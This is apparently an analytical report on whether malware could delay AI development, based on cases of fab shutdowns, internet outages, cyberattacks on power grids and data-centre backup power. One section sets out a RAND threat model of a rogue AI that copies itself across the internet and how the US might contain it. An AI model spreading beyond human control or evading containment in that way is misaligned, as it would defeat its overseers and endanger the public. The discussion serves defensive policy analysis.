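| TSMC, August 2018 | Accidental infection by a worm | Up to 3 days | NT$2.6 billion (US$85 million) | About 75% of delayed shipments made up within the quarter |
| X-FAB, July 2020 | Ransomware and a precautionary halt | About 1 to 2 weeks | No expected loss of revenue | Planned shutdowns brought forward |
| MKS Instruments, February 2023 | Ransomware | Weeks of disrupted orders and shipping | At least $200 million in revenue, much of it delayed | Operations restored by early May |
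| LG Energy Solution, December 2026 | Precautionary halt after an intrusion | About 1 to 2 days at most factories | Less than 314.5 billion won ($238 million), by a brokerage's estimate | 13 of 15 factories running by the third day |
| Intel Fab 28, October 2026 | Exploding gas cylinder | About 2 weeks | About $600 million in revenue over two quarters | Restart expected around 1 November |
| Western Digital and Toshiba, June 2019 | 13-minute power cut | About a month to return to normal | About 6 exabytes of flash memory | Normal operation expected by mid-July |
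| Samsung Austin, February 2021 | Power cut during a winter storm | About 6 weeks to near-normal production | 300 to 400 billion won | Near-normal by the end of March |
| TSMC, April 2024 | Earthquake | Up to 3 days | About NT$3 billion after insurance | Over 70% of tools working within 10 hours |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some companies reported lost revenue and others extra costs, and some sales may have been delayed rather than lost. But the fab shutdowns caused by malware were clearly among the milder cases.

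### What would a halt of several months take?

In the known malware cases at fabs, the machines could work again once staff had cleaned or checked the computers, which took about two weeks at most. To keep a fab shut for months, an attack would have to leave damage that restoring computers can't fix, or prevent the company from restoring them.

No known malware has destroyed a machine in a fab, but a fire at a Renesas fab in Naka, Japan, in March 2021 shows how long recovery from physical damage can take. The fire affected one building and damaged more than 20 machines. Production restarted after about four weeks, but the fab needed about three months to regain its full capacity, even though equipment makers hurried to supply replacements.

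TSMC and X-FAB each recovered from a single infection and then tightened their defences. Malware has not kept coming back faster than a chipmaker could remove it, a possibility that Bahrami and colleagues raised.

Interrupting the world's supply of AI chips for months would probably also require damaging several sites at once. In the TSMC outbreak, malware reached fabs in different cities within hours but stopped production only briefly. No known case combines that reach with lasting damage, and Maschmeyer's theory suggests that achieving both would be unusually difficult.

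All this evidence comes from an accident and from criminals who wanted money. Small groups using ordinary ransomware have not come close to wrecking a fab. There is no public case of a capable state trying to wreck one, so these incidents can't establish that a state would fail.

A state would also need to know how the physical process behaves, the problem Slayton described, and this is especially hard in chipmaking. Intel long had a policy, called "Copy Exactly!", of duplicating a successful fab down to small details, because its engineers couldn't always tell which differences would spoil the chips. Outsiders with stolen files would presumably find the process even harder to predict.

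However, fab networks that used to be isolated are becoming more exposed, according to *Breaking Point* (2026) from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. James Kaplan of the consultancy McKinsey, quoted by SEMI, calls modern fabs "digitally dense environments where every system influences another" and warns that an intrusion at a supplier or in an engineering system can now affect the whole production process. If he is right, another accidental outbreak could spread further than the one in 2018 and take longer to clean up, even if it damaged no equipment.

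## Could malware shut down the internet, and would that stop AI work?

The worm that hit TSMC in 2018 reached fabs in three cities because one company's network linked them. The internet, by contrast, consists of tens of thousands of independent networks, run by telecoms companies, cloud providers, universities and governments, that agree to pass traffic to one another. No malware has shut down the whole internet, but malware and ordinary mistakes have knocked out parts of it, occasionally for more than a day.

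### How the internet fits together

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find routes to each other. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass this information on, and each network chooses its own routes. When a cable breaks, the networks on either side withdraw the routes that used it, and traffic usually moves to other routes within minutes. Networks largely trust each other's announcements, so a mistake at one network can misdirect other networks' traffic, though newer security measures catch some false announcements.

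The Domain Name System (DNS) turns the names people type into the numerical addresses that computers use. The system has 13 "root servers" at the top. Twelve organisations run nearly 2,000 copies of them around the world, according to Vermeer (2025) in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the policy research organisation RAND. Many other computers temporarily store the answers they receive, so names keep working for a while even if the servers above them fail.

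Many networks connect at exchange points, buildings where companies plug their equipment into each other's. Undersea fibre-optic cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. The largest technology companies also have private links, including some undersea cables, so much of their traffic never passes through a public exchange point.

This structure makes local failures common and a global one unlikely. In August 2020 a faulty configuration crippled CenturyLink, one of the world's largest backbone networks, for about five hours. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, measured only a 3.5% fall in global traffic.

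### Slammer

Worms are the kind of malware most likely to disrupt the whole internet, because they spread without anyone's help. Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and was the fastest worm seen until then. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of the machines vulnerable to it.

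Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Getting there from a single machine takes about 16 doublings, so at its initial pace the worm would have needed less than two and a half minutes. It slowed down partly because it was running out of uninfected machines. Its own traffic also slowed it by clogging the networks it used to spread, according to Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003). The Code Red worm of 2001 infected nearly 360,000 machines, but most of those infections took place over 12 hours.

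The Slammer worm did harm only by flooding networks with billions of copies of itself, which slowed internet traffic significantly, according to SDSC, a supercomputing centre in San Diego. It didn't erase or steal anything. PBS's *Cyber War!* mentions disruption to banks, cash machines and an election in Canada. Paxson, Savage and colleagues conclude that the worm spread too quickly for people to respond.

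Most services affected by Slammer were working again by the end of the weekend. The worm stayed only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it, and Microsoft had published a fix for the underlying flaw six months earlier. Network operators also began blocking the worm's traffic within hours.

A worm that spread as fast as Slammer and also wiped the machines it infected would do much more lasting harm, but it probably wouldn't shut down the internet. Slammer could infect only machines running a particular Microsoft database program. Routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks, come from several manufacturers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

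### Viasat

The 2022 attack on the American satellite company Viasat did disable equipment. On 24 February, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers knocked out tens of thousands of modems that customers across Europe used to reach the internet through the company's KA-SAT satellite. They used a wiper, which is malware that erases data or disables devices instead of holding them for ransom. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

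Viasat said the satellite and its main ground equipment were unharmed, and it stabilised the network within several days. Getting customers back online took longer because the company couldn't restore many of the modems remotely. By the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating electricity.

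Some customers waited weeks because each modem needed individual attention. An attack in October 2023 disabled far more equipment, permanently breaking about 600,000 routers used by customers of one American internet provider. In both cases, people who used other providers stayed online.

### Accidents at the biggest companies

Some of the widest outages have come from companies' own mistakes. Their engineers already have the access that an intruder would have to steal, so these accidents give some idea of what a very successful attack on one company could do.

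On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook's engineers issued a command that disconnected its data centres from one another. The company's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the BGP routes to themselves, which made Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp unreachable from the rest of the internet. Engineers couldn't fix the fault remotely because their tools relied on the same network, so they had to go to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

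The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 resembled a worldwide wiper attack. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers an update that crashed their Windows machines. It withdrew the update in a little over an hour, but customers then had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The internet kept working, and Microsoft estimated that the fault had affected less than 1% of all Windows machines.

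Three large cloud failures followed in late 2025. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), two automated processes interfered with each other and left a blank DNS entry for an important database service. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud. In November an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, and many users couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude.

The longest of the recent outages began on 12 November 2026, when Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, cites trouble reports from 74 countries and territories within an hour. According to Microsoft's (2026) incident report, published eight days later, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers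 should have handled this load, but a hidden defect in Windows made them freeze. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, calls the result a cascading failure.

While repairing the outage, Microsoft announced progress, then found that some of its changes hadn't worked as expected. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Outage* that the company still had no estimate for a complete fix more than 30 hours after it began investigating. The fault didn't affect organisations that ran Microsoft's mail software on their own machines, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*.

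| Event | Cause | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, January 2003 | Worm | At least 75,000 machines | Hours to about two days |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Faulty maintenance command | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp worldwide | About 6 hours |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Wiper | Tens of thousands of satellite modems | Days to stabilise the network, weeks to replace modems |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | 8.5 million Windows machines | About 10 days to restore 99% of machines |
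| AWS, October 2025 | Conflict between automated DNS processes | One region, with customers worldwide | About 15 hours |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Faulty configuration change | A service that delivers web traffic worldwide | Over 8 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized configuration file | Many websites worldwide | About 3 hours at its worst, 6 in all |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Mistaken cleanup job | About 1,100 blocks of addresses | 6 hours |
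| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Windows defect under heavy load | 74 countries and territories | More than 24 hours |

Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the November failure, according to KIRO 7's *Microsoft attributes massive global email outage to technical issue* (2026). Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, likewise blames the year's major incidents mainly on software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. One of the ten did result from a deliberate attack, but a physical one. In March, drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging buildings and cutting off power.

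None of these events brought down the whole internet. The worst took out one company's services, and everything that relied on them, for about a day. An intruder might do more damage than a careless engineer by also sabotaging the recovery. But the victims of an attack, like the victims of these events, would know they were dealing with their own systems and would still have trusted staff who understood them.

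### Could a government do it on purpose?

Whole countries sometimes go offline, in some cases because their own government orders it. Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) covers government shutdowns as well as power failures and natural disasters. In January 2011 Egypt's government made the country's internet providers disconnect almost everyone for about five days, which it could do because it had power over the few companies that connected Egypt to the world.

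Vermeer asks whether the United States could shut down the internet everywhere to stop a rogue AI (one acting outside human control) that had spread copies of itself across the world and become an imminent threat to humanity or to the US government. Vox quotes Vermeer's complaint that when such scenarios come up, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". Vermeer considers only what the United States could do alone and at short notice, and finds serious problems with every option.

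One way to shut down the internet is to make the backbone networks withdraw their BGP routes, which would put most of it out of reach. The US government would need to control nearly all of the world's biggest backbone providers at once. Most of these providers are probably based abroad, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically.

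Vermeer thinks attacking DNS is more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers are headquartered in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But stored copies would keep many domain names working for up to a day, and network administrators often hold their own copies of the root file. An AI could also use numerical addresses instead of names.

Cutting the physical connections would be harder to get around. By one count there are more than 1,500 internet exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer accepts that disabling the busiest of these would disrupt most traffic and might isolate some regions, but thinks a complete disconnection is physically impossible in the time available. Satellites, links within countries and the big companies' private networks would remain.

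Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organise that work without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of critical infrastructure. The risks, according to the paper, include "massive economic harm" and significant harm to human well-being.

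Most of these obstacles would be worse for someone relying on malware. A government can order companies on its own territory to cooperate, whereas malware has to get into each network and stay there while the owners try to remove it. In other respects, the task would be easier than the paper suggests. The paper assumes an opponent clever enough to build its own routes and ignore DNS, but an AI company's staff and customers depend on DNS like everyone else. Slowing AI development also wouldn't require cutting every connection.

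The paper also discusses "digital vermin", a tool closer to the virus in the 2019 survey. These programs would copy themselves across the world's computers and use up processing power to keep it from a rogue AI. Vermeer likens them to malware that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, except that their calculations would be useless. The paper rates AI tools, including this one, as relatively more likely to work than an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative and warns that people might lose control of them. The programs would presumably also take processing power from hospitals, banks and anyone else whose computers they reached.

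### What AI work needs from outside

If malware took down the public internet for several days, AI companies would immediately have to stop some of their work but could continue the rest.

An internet outage would disrupt a training run inside a single data centre less than most other AI work, provided the run already had its data, because nearly all its traffic travels between chips in the same building or campus. Staff at home might be unable to monitor the run, but the chips would keep working. If the run stopped, engineers could resume it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress.

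Some kinds of training depend more on outside networks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Tasks that involve searching the web or using another company's software may be part of this training, and they would fail offline unless the developer kept its own copies of the pages and programs.

Training runs spread over several sites need links between cities, and a shutdown of the public internet might not affect those links either. Microsoft connects its distant AI sites with dedicated fibre. But private networks can fail too, as Facebook's backbone did in 2021. A similar fault at an AI company could halt a multi-site run while the public internet worked normally, though each site might still be able to continue with a smaller job.

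A few projects do train over the public internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on machines in several countries. The training method let the machines exchange results less often and continue if some of them dropped out. A complete internet shutdown would still stop a project like this, but such projects are tiny compared with the training runs of the leading developers.

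An internet shutdown would immediately cut users off from AI services. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT run across multiple data centres, which helps if one site fails but not if customers can't reach any of them. The developers would lose revenue for as long as the shutdown lasted. But their research might gain some computing power, because chips that normally answer users' questions would be idle. A company that could quickly switch those chips to training or experiments would recover part of what it lost.

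Many AI developers rent their machines and manage them through the cloud provider's control systems, the software that starts, stops and monitors computers. During the AWS outage of October 2025, virtual machines that were already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones. A training run could continue for a time under those conditions, but parts fail regularly in a large run, so it would eventually need a replacement machine and might not get one.

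Most of the disruption to research would probably come from staff losing access, since they often work from home or from an office far from the data centre. Those with a private connection to the site could continue, and others might travel there. AI agents that write code and run experiments could keep going if they ran in the same data centre as their work, until they needed something from outside or a decision from a person, but any that depended on another company's model would stop.

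The Microsoft failure of November 2026 is a small example of this dependence. CBS News' *Microsoft battling major worldwide outage* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both had problems connecting to Microsoft 365 tools. Stanciuc specifies that the problem was in the connectors that let ChatGPT and Claude use Microsoft's services. This inconvenienced customers who wanted an AI system to read their email, but it fell far short of halting the development of new models.

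Destructive malware inside an AI company's own network could delay its work more than a failure of the public internet would. In 2017 NotPetya, a wiper disguised as ransomware, spread through the shipping company Maersk. Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. An AI company hit in the same way might lose a week or two of research, and longer if it had no intact copies of its code and models. Its competitors would not be delayed unless the malware reached them too.

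## What has malware done to electricity supply?

Unlike malware in one AI company's network, a regional blackout can stop every local data centre that has no backup power. Hackers have deliberately cut off electricity at least three times, all in Ukraine. The two blackouts whose length is public each ended within six hours.

### Why most blackouts are short

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Automatic controls raise output within seconds. If that isn't enough, they disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. Parts of Israel lost power this way on 26 November 2026 after a short circuit at a generating unit, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Отключения электричества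 в ряде городов страны* (2026). Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026) reports that the outages lasted about 20 minutes.

A failure can spread if generators and power lines disconnect to avoid damage. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Operators had to restart power stations and reconnect customers gradually, matching supply to demand at each step. This took about 16 hours and would have taken far longer if the equipment had been destroyed.

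Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity as it moves between power stations, long-distance lines and cities, are the slowest equipment to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. Utilities have recently waited two to four years for some models, partly because new data centres need them too. A utility that loses one transformer can often use a spare or send power by another route, but not if it loses many at once. Widespread physical destruction can take many months to repair. After Hurricane Maria wrecked much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, mainly its lines and poles, the last customers waited about 11 months for electricity.

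Malware can in principle damage heavy electrical equipment. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrecked a large diesel generator in a test using only computer commands. No public report describes hackers destroying a large generator or transformer on a working grid.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened the circuit breakers, the switches that interrupt the current, at about 30 substations. Roughly 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The hackers also ran a wiper and disabled some of the equipment that let staff control the substations remotely. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

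The companies took much longer to repair their computers. More than two months later, their control centres still weren't fully working and staff had to operate some breakers manually. Their customers had electricity throughout that time.

The second blackout began shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, when hackers cut off a large substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of the electricity it normally used at that hour. In 2015 hackers had opened the breakers remotely, one after another, but this time malware that the security company ESET named Industroyer sent the commands automatically. Staff switched to manual control and restored the power in about 75 minutes.

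Industroyer's makers may have intended a long blackout rather than the short one it caused. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also meant to cause physical damage when crews restored the power, but that this part of the malware didn't work.

By Maschmeyer's count, the second attack took a year longer to prepare than the first. It used more advanced malware but caused a shorter outage. Some researchers think the second attack was partly a test. The United States has charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with both attacks. Security researchers call their unit Sandworm.

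### Ukraine during the full-scale invasion

In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Sandworm tried again with a new version of Industroyer. ESET and Ukraine's computer emergency team found the malware at an energy company and stopped it. A Ukrainian official said a successful attack would have left about two million people without electricity. MIT Technology Review obtained an early government document reporting that hackers had briefly switched off nine substations, but officials later called that report a mistake.

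Sandworm did cause an outage that October. The security company Mandiant disclosed it a year later, without saying where it happened, how many customers it affected or how long it lasted. The outage coincided with a wave of missile strikes on Ukraine's power system, and two days later the hackers ran a wiper on the victim's office network. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the incident as an example of hackers adding to the confusion of a physical attack. Mandiant thought the hackers might have taken as little as two months to develop the part of the attack that cut the power, far less time than they needed for the 2015 or 2016 attacks.

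Missiles and drones have done much more harm to Ukraine's grid than malware has. In November 2022 Ukraine's prime minister said Russian strikes had disabled almost half of the country's energy system. In *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that Russian strikes had caused prolonged blackouts in Kyiv, while pro-Russian hackers had put a propaganda image on the local electricity distributor's website, which residents used to find out about the outages.

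Russia has had strong motives, skilled hackers and years of practice attacking Ukraine's grid, so its modest results count against the idea that malware can easily keep a country without power. But a state has less need for malware when it is already firing missiles. One that wanted to slow a rival's AI projects without starting a war would have fewer alternatives, so it might put more effort into hacking.

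### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers attacked energy sites across Poland. CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes damage to control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thought the hackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but analyses indicated that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped at once.

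The same hackers tried to wipe computers at a combined heat and power plant, which generates electricity and supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Security software stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it had already started running, and stopped a second attempt later that day. Intruders had been active in the plant's network as early as March, although CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that they were the same people.

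The hackers had more success at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* says that they halted controllers at about seven in the morning, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. About half an hour later, while the hackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The plant stopped only briefly, and its customers didn't lose heat or electricity. Without the backups, recovery would presumably have taken much longer.

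The plant's managers at first assumed that a contractor doing maintenance that day had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated anyway because it knew about the other attacks. Some attacks elsewhere may therefore have been mistaken for ordinary faults. People also mistake faults for attacks. After the short circuit in Israel, the Times of India reported a cyberattack and asked whether Iran was responsible, but Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) found no confirmation in the newspaper's story.

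Researchers disagree about who attacked Poland. CERT Polska blames a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The Hacker News (2026) reports that ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, which they connect with Sandworm.

The hackers reached dozens of sites in one day without cutting off a single customer, which fits Maschmeyer's theory. Malware has cut off heating for longer than any electricity outage that researchers have firmly attributed to hackers. In January 2024 it left more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv without heating for almost two days.

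### Caracas, January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and parts of the city lost power. President Donald Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", which many people took to mean hacking.

Unnamed US officials later told the New York Times that American hackers had turned off the power in Caracas and were able to restore it within minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Power took much longer to return in some districts near the military base where the soldiers seized Maduro. SecurityWeek gives the newspaper's figure as up to 36 hours, while SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated* gives it as up to three days. A commentary in Fortune (2026) went further than the officials and denied that bombed towers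 or severed lines had caused the blackout.

Other observers think bullets and explosives could have caused the Caracas blackout. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of serious damage at three or more substations, and grid and military specialists who looked at them said this damage alone could explain the outages. Neither the Pentagon nor US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, had publicly confirmed a cyberattack on the grid. It is also unclear how much of the city lost power. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate with a team in the country, told CyberScoop that a few areas lost power for minutes and others for a couple of hours.

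In a statement reproduced by Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in conflicts, the national electricity company said on 4 January that the attack had severely damaged two substations and that dozens of neighbourhoods still had no power, so some places lost power for longer than "a couple of hours". The energy ministry said that one of the damaged substations supplied five areas, and the company's statement lists two of these as reconnected and three as still waiting for power. This strongly suggests that physical damage caused the longer outages.

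Venezuela's government blamed missiles, and it had no obvious reason to hide a cyberattack. Maduro had publicly blamed a US cyberattack for a huge blackout in 2019, although most experts attributed it to a fire and decaying equipment, according to RUSI.

The outages that lasted a few minutes are harder to explain. Hackers could have caused them, but so could damage elsewhere on the grid, or graphite bombs, which scatter conductive fibres that short-circuit electrical equipment. RUSI adds that Venezuela's grid is in such poor condition that it is hard to tell sabotage from an ordinary breakdown.

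Records from the grid's control computers could settle the question if they showed who or what opened the breakers, and when. It would also help to know whether the power failed before the first strikes, whether districts with undamaged substations lost power, and whether crews had to repair anything before it came back, but neither the records nor these details are public.

Even if the officials' account is true, it doesn't show how long hackers could have kept Caracas dark, because in that account they chose to turn the power back on. Mark Montgomery, a retired US rear admiral, told CyberScoop that a cyberattack is temporary because it is reversible. He estimated that planners probably needed months to find targets for hacking, compared with days for missiles. The network was also what he called "an easy cyber target", neglected and with little money for its defence.

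### Volt Typhoon and access in peacetime

A government can do those months of work before it has decided to attack. Security agencies call this pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States and its allies say works for the Chinese state.

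In February 2024 three US agencies, including the FBI, reported that the hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into the office networks of organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. The hackers had kept their access to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded "with high confidence" that the hackers wanted to be able to move from these networks into operational technology and disrupt it during a crisis or war. They based this partly on the choice of victims, many of which had little information worth spying for, and on the hackers' interest in industrial equipment.

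One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The town did not lose power, but Dragos found that the hackers had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days and had collected information about its operational technology and grid layout.

China denies any involvement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting a few months earlier had indirectly linked such intrusions to US support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an admission.

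There is strong evidence that these hackers had access, but weaker evidence of what they meant to do with it, because the agencies inferred intent mostly from behaviour and could publish only part of what they knew. China might want the access for a war over Taiwan, as a threat to deter the United States from joining one, or as an option its leaders may never use. The same access can also serve more than one purpose. RUSI considers it almost certain that the United States was inside Venezuelan networks to gather intelligence before the raid on Caracas, but cannot tell whether the Americans also used that access to disrupt anything.

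Access to an office network is also not enough by itself to cause a blackout, and no public report blames Volt Typhoon for one. The US agencies did not suggest that the hackers were interested in AI. Still, the case weakens the objection that sabotage takes too long to prepare. A government alarmed by a rival's AI project could act sooner if its hackers were already inside the utility that supplied the project's data centres and had not been discovered.

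### The FBI warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to attack organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, the industries and services a country can't do without. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attacks that were largely automated, from the first search for a weakness to the theft of data. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for all AI.

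Hackers had used ARTEX, an automated hacking tool, against energy and semiconductor companies, among many others, since at least August, according to an FBI alert quoted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). In the newer warning, the FBI didn't identify the hackers or name the government agencies they had attacked.

These warnings are about break-ins and stolen data, and neither mentions a power cut. They suggest that more intruders are trying to get into power grid companies and chipmakers. In the Ukrainian cases, the hackers spent months after breaking in learning how to turn off the electricity.

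### How long the outages lasted

| Event | Cause | Who lost power | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Hackers opened breakers | About 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Industroyer | About a fifth of the city's night-time demand | About 75 minutes | Staff switched to manual control |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | New version of Industroyer | Nobody, according to officials | None | Defenders stopped the malware |
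| Ukraine, October 2022 | Hackers, during missile strikes | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Poland, December 2025 | Wipers and sabotaged controllers | Nobody | One plant stopped briefly | Staff reloaded controllers from backups |
| Caracas, January 2026, shorter outages | Disputed | Unclear | Minutes | Hackers restored the power, according to US officials |
| Caracas, January 2026, longer outages | Probably physical damage | Dozens of neighbourhoods | Hours to 3 days | Crews repaired the grid |
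| Israel, November 2026 | Short circuit | Parts of several cities | About 20 minutes | Utility restored supply |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Grid failure | Almost all of both mainlands | Up to about 16 hours | Operators restarted the grid in stages |
| Puerto Rico, September 2017 | Hurricane | Almost the whole island | Up to about 11 months | Crews rebuilt lines and poles |

The confirmed malware blackouts of known length were shorter than the accidental one in Spain and Portugal, and ended when people closed breakers by hand. The outages that lasted for days or months involved broken equipment. To hold back AI for months by cutting off electricity, hackers would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or cause new blackouts faster than crews could end them. They have apparently tried and failed to destroy such equipment, and there is no public case of them causing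 blackouts that quickly.

All the confirmed blackouts from malware happened in Ukraine, which may have been unusually good at recovering. Its crews were used to operating old substations by hand. A more automated grid, with fewer people who know how to run it manually, might be without power for longer after the same attack.

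## What happens to an AI data centre when power or equipment fails?

The longest blackout that malware is publicly known to have caused lasted six hours. An AI data centre with working generators might keep running through a blackout of that length. Without them the chips would stop, but a training run could resume afterwards with little work lost. Damage to the building or its electrical equipment is far more serious, because repairs can take months.

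### From the power failure to the restart

When the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, describes three common designs in its *Incident Review*. Some data centres have large units that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment from a bank of batteries. Others put small battery units in the racks that hold the servers. A third design uses a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

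The batteries only have to last until the generators are running, usually a few minutes at most. After that, the site can continue for as long as it has fuel and the generators keep working. Operators often store enough diesel for a day or two, so in a longer blackout they depend on deliveries.

Cooling needs electricity too. A rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips uses 190 to 230 kilowatts (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*). Almost all of that becomes heat, roughly as much as a hundred household heaters produce. If the cooling fails, built-in protection slows the chips and then switches them off, so a data centre can stop while it still has power. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading at CME, a futures exchange, for about ten hours.

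A site with batteries but no generators can use its last few minutes of power to shut down in an orderly way, which for a training run means saving a final checkpoint. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 AI chips on which a save took about 18 to 32 seconds, so even two minutes of battery power would have been enough. Without any backup, a power failure erases everything in the chips' memory, and the run has to go back to the last checkpoint on permanent storage.

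Restarting takes longer than stopping. Staff have to bring back the cooling, storage and networks before the chips, and some parts may not survive the restart. They also have to add the load gradually. Meta's engineers describe power swings of "tens of megawatts" when an entire training job starts or stops, in a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer. NERC warns that large loads could cause problems on the grid if they all return in an uncontrolled way.

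Finally, the software has to load the checkpoint and the training data. This took 33 minutes on average on Lablup's cluster, and the job didn't always start properly. The system could retry automatically, but only four of 12 series of retries succeeded. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours when staff restarted the job.

### What the largest AI sites have

Public information about backup power at the largest AI sites is patchy. Microsoft leaves out the usual backup for its AI chips where it considers the grid connection reliable enough. xAI's site in Memphis has large batteries, which the local chamber of commerce described in 2025 as backup for outages and periods of high demand. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has gas turbines. These details don't show how much of each site could run without the grid, or for how long.

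More sites may get their own power stations because grid connections are scarce. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ireland's grid operator has required new data centres above a certain size to provide generation on site or nearby since December 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, plans to offer faster connections to customers who bring their own supply. A site with its own power station has two sources of electricity if it can also draw enough from the grid. If it can't, it depends on the power station instead of the grid, and the power station can also fail.

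Grid operators already expect many large customers to have generators. During a heatwave on 2 July 2026, the grid operator PJM warned that it might require these customers to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation. PJM didn't use this measure.

### The disconnections in Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, many of them suddenly switched to backup power.

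The first time was on 10 July 2024, when a device that protects a power line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centres took about 1,500 megawatts of load off the grid themselves, and the utility didn't disconnect anyone. NERC found that many had controls that switched to backup power after several voltage drops in quick succession. Staff then had to reconnect these data centres manually, and about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

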